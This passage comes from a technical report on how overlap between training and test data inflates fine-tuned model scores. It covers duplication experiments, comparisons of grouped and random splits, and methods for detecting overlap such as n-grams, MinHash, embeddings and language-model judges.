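The model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, and the training examples included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. As a further comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo on the texts in its own training data that were closest in meaning to the benchmark questions by a numerical measure, excluding duplicates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a range where a result covers several kinds of duplicate or several sources of text.

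| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
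| ZebraLogic | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The clearest result is from MuSR, where scores rose by the same amount, about 20 points, on mysteries the model had trained on and on those it had not, so recall of particular stories contributed almost nothing.

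On MBPP, exact duplicates raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like plain recall. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain on the unseen half is suggestive at best. The ZebraLogic results give little support for the general claim. Exact duplicates helped on both halves, but semantic duplicates did not, and the version with all three changes lowered the score by more than 8 points. Olmo's earlier training data also contained about half of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, so the model had already been trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

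Training on similar texts did not produce a clear gain on any of the three. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication drives the gains and that a shared topic is not enough. When they looked through the closest matches for MuSR, however, they found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. The null result therefore rules out a benefit from vaguely related text, but doesn't show how much the model would have gained from murder mysteries with entirely different clue trees. It might have gained as much as it did from duplicates, since the gain on the unseen half was just as large as on the seen half.

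### Smaller doses of duplication

The model in these experiments trained only on duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second set with a more realistic proportion. From their search of Olmo's training data, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP question. To apply this rate to MuSR, they took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 questions in the seen half. Another run used four exact copies of each question instead, and a clean run used no duplicates.

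After ten passes through the data, the models trained with semantic duplicates outscored the clean models on the unseen half by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. The Olmo result is the least secure, because there was no difference halfway through training and part of the later gap came from a drop in the clean model's score.

The models trained on exact copies both recalled the questions they had seen and learned regularities that helped with the others. Qwen3 scored 99.2% on the half it had seen and 65.6% on the unseen half, where the clean model scored 59.0%. Qwen3.5 scored 100% and 75.0%, against 63.3% for its clean version on the unseen half. With semantic duplicates, the gap between the halves shrank to 4.7 points for Qwen3 and 2.9 for Qwen3.5. The new stories in these duplicates removed most of what the models could recall, but the models kept what they had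 learned about MuSR mysteries in general. Rewording a factual question leaves its answer unchanged, so a model can still answer it correctly from recall.

The amount of duplication is realistic for any one question, but not for the benchmark as a whole. The researchers duplicated all 125 questions at once, so MuSR problems made up 5% of the training data, while their search found none in Olmo's real fine-tuning data. But 5% is low for a team that generates its own questions. All 4,500 of the fruit-growing team's training pairs, for example, come from the same corpus and generator as its test questions.

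### Leakage or narrow learning?

A model that solves 87% of murder mysteries it has never seen has learned to solve that kind of mystery. The effect of the teacher model's quality supports this. Olmo reached 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning for the exact duplicates, and 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it. The teachers themselves scored 84.0% and 91.6% on the benchmark, respectively. If Olmo had only stored the solutions, the quality of the reasoning should have mattered less, and its score on the unseen half should not have improved.

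As with templated mathematics problems, whether the gain is leakage depends on what the score should measure. MuSR's designers built it to test multistep reasoning in general, and 87% overstates that ability. But it is the right figure for someone who needs to solve more mysteries from the same software. Spiesberger and colleagues mention a related objection to their own work, that narrow learning may be all users need if developers can train models on every common task. They reply that developers should then say openly that they have dropped the usual assumption that training and test data are separate.

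The control benchmarks are too weak to establish how narrow the learning is. Before fine-tuning, Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%. A model scoring that close to chance may become a better reasoner without its score changing. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so better puzzle-solving might not raise the score there. HumanEval is the best matched of the three, and it is the one on which the score improved, from 55.3% to 67.0% with semantic duplicates. In the smaller-dose runs, Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged control score is only weak evidence against transfer, and recommend choosing a control on which the model scores well above chance.

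Even under a grouped split, the fruit-growing team's model can reuse common answers and benefit from having learned how this generator asks questions and what English growers tend to write. Some of what it learned, such as answering briefly and in the right units, will help real growers, but the habit of answering "September or October" will help only those in a similar climate. Both raise the test score, because the test questions still come from the same corpus as the training questions.

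## How large is the inflation when the same model is scored under both kinds of split?

A researcher can measure inflation by training and testing a model twice with the same data and training method, once with a question-level split and once with a grouped split, then subtracting the grouped-split score from the question-level score. In published comparisons, this gap ranges from about zero to 48 points.

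The gap between the two scores is only an estimate of inflation. It will be too small if the grouped split leaves some overlap in place, for example when two articles in different groups report the same announcement. The split may also remove training material that the finished model would have, which lowers the score under that split and makes the gap too large. This happens if the corpus has only three articles on quinces and all three go to the test set, because the model must then answer questions about quinces without having trained on any of those articles.

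### Generated questions

No one seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a language model on question-answer pairs generated from documents and scores it under both a question-level and a document-level split. There are project reports instead, such as *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists at the ATLAS experiment. The assistant's developers used 4,000 question-answer pairs from each of three sources for fine-tuning and 1,000 for testing, and a model wrote the questions for two of the sources. They state that no question is in more than one set, but that can also be true of a question-level split, where different questions from the same document can be in both sets.

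The closest experiment comes from a drug discovery paper, *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist*. Liang, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small language models to turn a request, such as "generate 20 candidate molecules for this protein and rank them", into a plan that lists which of 18 software tools to run, in what order and with what settings. They first specified valid sequences of tools, called workflows, and then had GPT-5.5 write several requests for each one. Each workflow therefore corresponds to a source document, and the requests correspond to the questions generated from it.

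They split the 1,263 pairs of requests and plans in two ways. One split assigned each request at random, so requests for the same workflow could be in both the training and test sets. The other put all requests with the same ordered sequence of tools in the same set. The table gives two scores for each split, in percent. "Exact sequence" is the share of plans with all the right tools in the right order. "Tool choice" is an F1 score, which gives partial credit by combining the share of chosen tools that belong in the plan with the share of required tools that the model chose.

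| Model | Exact sequence, split by request | Exact sequence, split by workflow | Tool choice, split by request | Tool choice, split by workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, base | 6.5 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 96.1 | 54.8 | 98.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 8.0 | 11.0 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93.7 | 50.8 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B, base | 8.5 | 3.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
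| Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 45.2 | 98.2 | 91.0 |

The gap for the fine-tuned models is 41 to 48 points on exact sequences but only 6 to 8 on tool choice. Requiring the whole sequence to be correct widens a gap when an answer has many parts. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of five steps right 98% of the time will get the whole plan right about 90% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will do so only about 59% of the time.

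The two tests used different requests, 127 in one and 126 in the other, but the second does not appear to have been harder, since the base models chose tools about as well or better on it. The base models' scores exclude the 26% to 44% of their outputs that did not follow the required format, but that share was similar on both tests.

The fruit-growing team's gap could be smaller or larger than the gap for workflows. It should be smaller because two questions about one article usually have different answers, whereas two requests for one workflow have the same sequence of tools as their answer. But it could be larger because planning is partly a general skill, and the fine-tuned models still got about half of the new workflows exactly right. A general skill won't help a model give the height of a new pear rootstock if it has never seen the figure.

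*FictionalQA* found only a small gap, because training on documents about some of its invented events helped almost as much with questions about the others. Accuracy rose further when the split held out some documents about every event, instead of all the documents about some events, so that the model trained on at least one account of each. However, the model trained on documents rather than question-answer pairs, for fewer than five passes, and the test was multiple choice. The evidence on generated questions is therefore consistent with a wide range of gaps and doesn't support a typical figure.

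### Several examples from one document

An older experiment used text labelled by people, with a structure closer to that of the growers' data. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) used AIMed, a dataset for training models to recognise which proteins a sentence describes as interacting. A sentence that names several proteins supplies one example for each pair, with nearly identical wording. A random split can therefore put the same sentence in both the training and test sets, much as a question-level split does when a generator writes several questions from one sentence.

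The researchers divided the dataset into ten parts, first at random and then by document. BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, scored an F1 of 77.9 with the random split and 64.4 with the split by document. Two older neural networks fell from 71.7 to 58.7 and from 69.9 to 56.1. All three models lost 13 to 14 points despite their quite different designs.

Splitting by document greatly reduced the similarity between training and test text. The researchers scored how similar each test example was to its closest training example, on a scale where 100 means the same words in the same proportions. The average fell from 97 to 67. When they compared sequences of three words instead, it fell from 73 to 21.

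Elangovan and colleagues also used a method that does not require a second split. They fine-tuned BERT, a general language model, on four other datasets and grouped the test examples into bands by their similarity to the closest training example. On a dataset for recognizing chemical names in patents, F1 was 85.6 for examples with a similarity between 25 and 50, and 96.7 for those above 75. On a dataset for recognizing gene names, F1 rose from 74.5 to 87.1 over the first three bands, then fell to 78.5 in the most similar band, which contained only 47 of 5,000 examples. On a third dataset, F1 rose with similarity while accuracy fell, which they tentatively attributed to a different mix of classes in the training and test sets.

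### Familiar questions may also be easier

Comparing familiar with unfamiliar test questions under one split can greatly overstate inflation, because the two kinds may differ in difficulty. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) shows how much this matters by making that comparison and also comparing scores between two splits of the same data. The task is to assign a product code to a short purchase description, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". The data are purchases by California and Washington State agencies, which repeatedly buy the same things. Under a random split, about 61% of test descriptions also occur in the training set. Gupta's grouped split puts all purchases with the same description in either the training set or the test set.

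Gupta's fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 43.8% of California test descriptions correctly with the random split and 40.4% with the grouped split, where every test description was unfamiliar. The gap was 3.4 points. Within the random split, the model scored 54.0% on familiar descriptions and 29.6% on unfamiliar ones. Using that 29.6% as the baseline would put the inflation at 14.2 points. On the Washington data, the gap between the two splits was 4.1 points, and using the random split's unfamiliar descriptions as the baseline would give 8.6.

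A likely reason is that descriptions with no match in the training set tend to be of unusual purchases, which are hard to classify. The grouped test set also contains common purchases, which are easier even when the model has not trained on the exact description. Gupta adds that the grouped training set is more varied, which helps the model, and that near-duplicates and shared brand names still occur in both the training and test sets.

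The lower figure can still be the right forecast for some uses. Gupta's company sells a product that first looks up descriptions its customers have already coded and uses a model only for the rest. Reviewers at three organisations accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions from the model. This is close to the 31.9% that the best simple classifier scored on unfamiliar California descriptions under the random split, and well below the 40.8% it scored under the grouped split. The close match may be partly luck, because acceptance rates differed by about nine percentage points between the organisations. Gupta also has a commercial interest in the product.

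### What the members of a group share

Studies of program code usually treat a software project as the group, because its files share function names, conventions and authors. *JavaVulBench* (2026) tested models on detecting security flaws in Java code. UniXcoder's F1 was 44.6 with a random split and 29.8 when no project appeared in both the training and test sets. GraphCodeBERT's fell from 34.3 to 25.6. CodeBERT's fell to zero because it labelled all code as safe, but this exaggerates the loss, since a different cut-off for calling code unsafe could have raised its score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) finds that security fixes from one repository also cluster together, and concludes that only grouped splits give faithful estimates for new projects.

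Grouping by the wrong unit can leave much of the inflation in place. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts how soon developers will remove a line of code. The model is scored by concordance, the chance that it puts two lines in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.83 when each file's lines were kept together in either the training or the test set, but about 0.75 when lines were grouped by the commit that added them. Testing on later data gave 0.72. A commit is a set of changes saved together, often across several files, so splitting by file could still put lines from one commit in both sets. A team that groups questions by article has the same problem when several articles report one announcement.

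One of the largest gaps comes from image recognition. Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, trained a network to identify the type of Hebrew script on 715 pages from 171 manuscripts. It classified 97% of pages correctly when other pages of the same manuscripts could be in the training set, and 54% when they could not. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 36 to 50 points. The network had learned to recognise particular manuscripts, even from parts of the page without writing. On image fragments that software had flagged as blank, it named the right script 73% of the time with the first split and 25% with the second.

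Other differences between the splits may account for part of this gap. The network trained on nearly all the manuscripts each time with the page-level split, but on only 136 or 137 with the grouped split. The grouped split also did not balance the types of script. Naryzhnyi and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these effects from the effect of training on other pages of the test manuscripts.

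The network scored only 39% on the dataset's official test of 41 unseen manuscripts. These manuscripts were not unusually hard, because the network scored 58% on the same 41 in the grouped experiment, where it could train on more pages, including pages from other manuscripts in that set. The score from a grouped split within one collection can therefore still overestimate performance on new collections.

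The page-level split also hid the network's overconfidence on new manuscripts. Its average confidence on pages from those manuscripts was 70%, but it was right only 54% of the time. On pages from familiar manuscripts, it was right 97% of the time, with an average confidence of 92%.

### What makes the gap large or small

A simple model separates the main causes. Let *q* be the chance that a training question gives away the answer to a particular test question from the same document. With *k* questions per document and a fraction *t* of questions in the test set, the expected share of test questions with a given-away answer is:

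*g* = 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *t*))ᵏ⁻¹

This assumes that each training question gives away the answer independently. If the model scores *r* on these questions and would score *b* on them without that help, then:

*inflation* = *g* × (*r* − *b*)

Suppose *q* is 5%, *t* is 10%, *r* is 90% and *b* is 60%. The 5% is invented, and the other three figures come from the fruit-growing example.

| Questions per document (*k*) | Answers given away (*g*) | Inflation |
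|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 17% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 34% | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 58% | 17.5 points |
| 50 | 90% | 26.9 points |

Nearly every test question shares a document with a training question once there are five questions per document, but inflation continues to grow well beyond five. It grows more slowly if the generator draws repeatedly on a few passages, because some test questions then have many helpful training questions and others have none.

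Having few examples per group keeps the inflation small only if *q* is also small. Half the Hebrew manuscripts had four pages or fewer, yet the gap between the two splits was still 43 points, because the network can learn from a single page what the rest of the manuscript looks like.

The score *r* depends on how well the model retains individual training examples. One method in Gupta's comparison does little more than store these examples and copy the code from the most similar description. On the California data, switching to the grouped split lowered its score by 8.6 points, compared with 3.4 for DistilBERT and 1.3 for a method that stores only an average for each code.

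Larger language models generally retain more, as in *FictionalQA*, where they learned more from the documents. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, on new answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Nearly all the judges did worse on unfamiliar questions, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had the largest drop under each training method. Neither study isolates the effect of size on the gap between two splits.

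None of these studies varied the number of passes through the training data under both kinds of split, so they don't show whether longer training increases the inflation. As training went on in *FictionalQA*, the models became able to reproduce whole passages of the training documents, but their predictions of other documents about the same events improved at first and then got worse. Long training may therefore help most with test questions that closely match the training questions, and less with questions that ask about the same facts in another way.

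The method of fine-tuning may also matter. Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, pretrained two versions of a code model, one with certain test examples in its data and one without. After fine-tuning, the version that had trained on those examples did better on them, especially with light methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Light fine-tuning may preserve what the model memorised in pretraining, so this result does not show that LoRA makes a model memorise more of its fine-tuning data. LoRA doesn't prevent inflation, however, since Liang and colleagues used it for all three of their models and still found inflation.

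The score *b* is high when the base model already knows the answer. Most current models can probably name the bacterium that causes fire blight, so a training question about it adds little. For a fact found only in the document, such as the height of a new rootstock, *b* is close to zero and nearly every correct answer to a given-away question is inflation. Questions about internal manuals, recent reports and other unpublished material should therefore produce larger gaps than questions about textbook knowledge.

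**Open-book or closed-book testing.** An open-book test also raises *b*, because the model can find the answer in the prompt. This helps explain why the open-book model that Lewis and colleagues tested lost less on new questions than the closed-book ones. But an open-book test does not remove inflation. The protein models always had the relevant sentence in their input and still lost 13 to 14 points when Elangovan and colleagues split the data by document.

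The inflation depends on so many factors that the fruit-growing team cannot correct its 75% by subtracting a standard amount. Gupta also warns against applying one study's correction factor to another study's results.

### Changes in the ranking of methods

Inflation differed between models in Gupta's Washington data, so the leaking test was not a reliable way to choose between them. With the random split, the method that copies the code of the most similar description scored 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. DistilBERT led by 3.6 points with the grouped split, by 3.5 on later purchases and by 2.3 on purchases from new suppliers. Gupta trained DistilBERT only once for each split, so these leads do not account for variation between training runs.

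The effect is larger in a comparison of hallucination detectors, which predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses ScientistQA, where a model must decide which of two scientists fits a description. The dataset has several questions about each person. The paper's own detector removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. The paper compares it with a small neural network that makes its prediction from the language model's internal state.

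The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5. "Known" means the researchers first checked that the model knew the relevant facts.

| Model and questions | Word removal, split by person | Word removal, split by question | Internal state, split by person | Internal state, split by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
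| Llama, known | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, known | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

With the split by person, word removal scores 0.14 to 0.17 higher than the internal-state detector in every row. With the split by question, the two are within about 0.02 of each other, and the internal-state detector is ahead in two rows. Tong and colleagues suggest that the internal-state detector can learn patterns specific to each person. For example, it might learn that the model is usually wrong about a particular scientist, which doesn't help with anyone else.

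The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers tested every question in turn for the split by person but used separate 20% test sets for the split by question, and they acknowledge that this difference may also affect the gap. They give the first internal-state score as 0.765 in their table but 0.730 in the text. They also describe the comparison as unfinished for Mistral and Qwen, although the table includes both. Word removal is their own method, so they have an interest in the split that favours it.

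A further test supports the ranking from the split by person. The researchers trained both kinds of detector on ScientistQA, using Llama, then applied them without further training to 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Word removal scored 0.931 and the internal-state detector 0.677, although the two had scored almost the same under the split by question.

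## How can overlap between training and test questions be detected?

Most checks for overlap compare the test data with the training data, and a few examine models' scores. The simplest check requires only a list of source documents, while the most demanding uses a language model to judge thousands of pairs of questions. The more demanding checks catch overlap that the simpler ones miss, but a team should start with the simpler ones because they may be enough to show that a split is unsound.

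### Source identifiers

If the team recorded which document each question came from, it can count the test questions whose source document also supplied training questions. In the fruit-growing example, that is practically all 500. The team can do the same count for any other unit it recorded, such as a chunk, an author or one of the briefs in Bommarito's library benchmark.

Some identifiers cover several documents, such as the family identifier that links patent filings for one invention. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, looked for patents in different sets that shared a family identifier, and for patents with nearly the same text. Comparing the text can catch relationships that nobody recorded.

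Counting shared documents gives only a rough measure of overlap. The count includes unrelated questions that come from the same document, and it misses overlap between questions from different documents that repeat the same fact, as when five magazines reported on the same pear rootstock.

### Exact matches

To find exact matches, software first normalises the text by removing trivial differences. When Lewis and colleagues looked for test answers that also occurred in training, they converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation and articles such as "the", and made the spacing uniform. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a similar audit that joins each question to its answer, normalises the result and computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Comparing hashes is fast even for millions of items.

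One changed word defeats this check. "Why should growers disinfect their pruning shears?" does not match "Why should growers disinfect your pruning shears?"

The measured overlap also depends on whether the team compares whole items or their parts. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examined a dataset in which each item has two sentences and a condition under which to judge their similarity. Only 0.042% of the test items appeared in full in the training set, but 27% of the test sentences and 41% of the test conditions did. A team with question-answer pairs should therefore search separately for repeated questions, repeated answers and repeated pairs.

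### Shared word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, or sometimes tokens. The usual rule is to flag a test item if it shares any n-gram of a chosen length with the training data. OpenAI used 13 words for GPT-3 and a similar rule of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found n-gram lengths from 10 to 20.

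Such lengths do not suit short generated questions. "How long should the tape stay on an apple tree after grafting?" has 12 words, so a rule that requires 13 matching words in the question would miss even an exact copy. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reduced this problem by joining each question to its answer and accepting matches of 6 to 13 tokens. The researchers expected this to catch more overlap but also raise more false alarms.

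False alarms often come from standard wording. Yang and colleagues cite two different algebra questions with the same answer options, "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". *MiST* (2026), which trained models for cybersecurity, used a 13-gram filter that removed about 3.8% of the training samples. Most were synthetic texts that shared identifiers of attacks or software flaws with the test questions. A shared identifier may mean that the training text contains the answer, or only that both texts mention the same attack or flaw. An n-gram count does not distinguish between these cases.

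Any rule of this kind can miss overlap when a question is reworded. The other question about grafting tape was "When can a grower take the tape off a newly grafted apple tree?" The longest word sequences it shares with the first question are "the tape" and "apple tree", so even a rule based on three-word matches would miss the overlap.

### Jaccard similarity and containment

Instead of looking for a single shared n-gram, software can measure how many two texts have in common. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of distinct n-grams in two texts. In this use, n-grams are often called shingles. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number that occur in either text:

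*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Containment is the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the other:

*C*(*A* in *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

Suppose a short tip in the test data consists of one sentence: "Keep the tape on a grafted tree for six weeks." A longer passage in the training data includes it:

Growers should wrap the join of a grafted tree tightly to keep out rain and leave the tape on for six weeks. They should then cut the tape on the side away from the bud and check every week for new growth.

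The tip has 10 words and therefore 8 three-word shingles. The passage has 42 words and 40 shingles, including all 8 from the tip.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 3-gram | 8 shared | match |
| Any shared 13-gram | the tip has only 10 words | no match |
| Jaccard similarity | 8 / 40 | 0.20 |
| Containment of the tip in the passage | 8 / 8 | 1.00 |
| Containment of the passage in the tip | 8 / 40 | 0.20 |

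The training data contains every word of the tip, but a Jaccard similarity of 0.20 suggests that the texts are barely related. Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the number of shingles in the smaller set divided by the number in the larger. The common threshold of 0.8 therefore misses any pair in which one text has less than 80% as many shingles as the other, even if the longer text contains all of the shorter one.

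Computing the similarity of every pair takes too long in a large corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) uses 298,102 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918, or about 44 billion pairs. MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity faster. It turns each shingle into an arbitrary number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The smallest number across both texts is equally likely to come from any of their shingles, and the two texts have the same minimum only if it comes from a shared one. The chance that the minimums match is therefore *J*. Kocur used 64 hash functions. The share of them that give both texts the same minimum estimates *J*, with a standard error of 0.05 when *J* is 0.8.

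A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, finds pairs worth comparing. Kocur divided the 64 numbers into 8 bands of 8, and a pair became a candidate if all the numbers in at least one band matched:

*P*(candidate) = 1 − (1 − *J*⁸)⁸

This gives a 99% chance of selecting a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a 77% chance for one at 0.8, so the search misses almost a quarter of pairs right at the threshold. For a pair at 0.2, the chance is 0.002%. The fruit-growing team doesn't need these shortcuts because its 500 articles make 124,750 pairs, which a computer can compare directly.

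Teams can apply these measures to the source documents instead of the questions. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, compared the Wikipedia articles behind their generated training data with the texts in their test datasets, using MinHash and a threshold of 0.8. This can detect a shared article even if the questions about it have no words in common. But if a test dataset stores only one paragraph of an article, that paragraph would score far below 0.8 against the whole article, whereas containment would detect the match.

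### An audit of a Polish corpus

Kocur's audit shows how much overlap can remain after deduplication with a Jaccard threshold. Removing near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.8 had eliminated 418 documents, or 0.225% of the text. After further cleaning, Kocur held out a random 1% of the documents from each of the corpus's two sources, 2,944 in all, and measured the share of each document's five-word shingles that occurred anywhere in the training documents.

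In 51 of the held-out documents the containment was at least 0.9, and the highest value was 0.998. Some of these documents were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice under neighbouring identifiers, and others were books that two libraries had scanned separately. The newspaper duplicates had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just under the threshold. Two texts with equal numbers of shingles share 2*J* / (1 + *J*) of them, which is 86% at a similarity of 0.75.

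Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of 0.5 or more to the training set, then measured containment again. One round is not enough, because a document moved to training may contain text from another that is still held out. The highest containment fell from 0.998 to 0.896 on the second measurement and 0.495 on the third. By then Kocur had moved 180 documents, about 6% of the original test set and more than three times as many as the 51 most obvious cases.

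Up to half the shingles in any of the remaining 2,764 documents can still occur in the training data. The check also misses a second edition of a book if the spelling differs. Some words spelled with "-cya" in old Polish texts are spelled with "-cja" in later ones, and changing one letter alters every shingle that includes the word. Kocur acknowledges that such editions could make the models look better than they are.

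The audit also considered the simpler default split in Kocur's training program, which sorts the documents by filename, joins them and holds out the last 1%. Filenames in this corpus begin with the source, so the held-out part would have contained all 2,714 documents from a library of transcribed literature, leaving none for training, and only 113 from the Internet Archive. The models' prediction error per token was higher on the transcribed documents, by about seven-tenths of the improvement from moving up one model size, although the error per byte was lower. A team that used the default could easily have misread its models' progress. Checking for overlap would not have revealed the fault, because the test set was unrepresentative of the corpus.

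### Similarity in meaning

To find reworded questions, teams use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors **a** and **b** align:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An older method, TF-IDF, represents each text as a vector with one number for each word, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. It finds texts that share unusual words, but not texts that say the same thing in different words.

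Two questions can have embeddings with a high cosine similarity without being duplicates. "How long should the tape stay on a grafted apple tree?" and the same question about a plum tree would have very similar embeddings, although the answers differ. Yang and colleagues found it hard to distinguish a reworded history question from other questions on the same subject. A similarity search can also miss translated duplicates, since an embedding model that was not trained on several languages may place a question far from its translation.

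Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often texts with a given cosine similarity are duplicates. They searched the training data of Olmo 3 for texts similar to programming problems from two benchmarks, MBPP and the more difficult CodeForces, and had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. Among 128,408 pairs of a training text and a test problem, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag many pairs that are not duplicates and miss the duplicates with lower similarity.

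The most similar training item is often not the duplicate. For CodeForces, the top match was a duplicate for 28% of problems, but about three-quarters had a duplicate among the top 100 matches in each part of the training data. On the simpler MBPP tasks, the top match was enough to find a duplicate for about 90% of them.

These figures apply only to one embedding model and two sets of programming problems. Different embedding models can give the same pair very different scores, so a threshold from one study does not carry over to another.

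Two quite different questions can also overlap by depending on the same fact. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, generated 6,588 training questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested their models on three benchmarks that also draw on Wikidata. They concluded that the training and test questions did not overlap, because every test question had a cosine similarity below 0.85 to its closest training question. This is good evidence against copied questions, but it doesn't rule out shared facts. Each generated question came with the database entries that support its answer, and one of the benchmarks provides such entries too, so comparing the entries would be a more direct test.

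### A language model as judge

A language model can read two questions and decide whether learning one is enough to answer the other. Judging every pair would be expensive, since the fruit-growing team's 500 test questions and 4,500 training questions make 2.25 million pairs. To avoid this problem, Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the training items most similar to each test item, then asked GPT-4 about only those. With 20 candidates per test question, the fruit-growing team would need 10,000 judgements.

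What counts as overlap depends on the instruction given to the judge. *IronLLM* (2026) counted a training example only if it matched a benchmark question in both meaning and what the question tested. That rule would exclude a training question about how long Conference pears keep at −1 °C when the test question is about the right storage temperature. For generated questions, it is better to ask the judge whether the training question and its answer give away the answer to the test question. The candidates should then include all training questions from the same document, about eight more per test question, because a question that gives away the answer may not be similar enough to the test question to rank in the top 20. The share of test questions with at least one training question that gives away the answer is an estimate of *g*, the share of answers given away in the earlier formula for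 inflation.

Language models used to judge whether two tasks are duplicates make mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash's judgements with their own labels on 190 pairs of programming tasks. The model identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It did worse when the test task was a special case or a component of the training task, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It mislabelled at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

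That last rate is low, but it matters when duplicates are rare. Suppose 100 of the growers' 10,000 candidate pairs are true duplicates. A judge that recognises 96% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of other pairs would flag 96 true duplicates and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the flagged pairs would be duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to recheck the flagged pairs. They also trained two smaller models to imitate the judge. On pairs held out from this training, about 97% of the pairs these models flagged were duplicates according to the original judge. One model found 84% of the duplicates and the other 89%.

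### Published filters on known duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found in this way. The table shows the percentage of confirmed duplicate pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13 shared words, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83 | 0.10 |
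| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Detection of copied code | – | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings at 0.8 | – | 0.20 |
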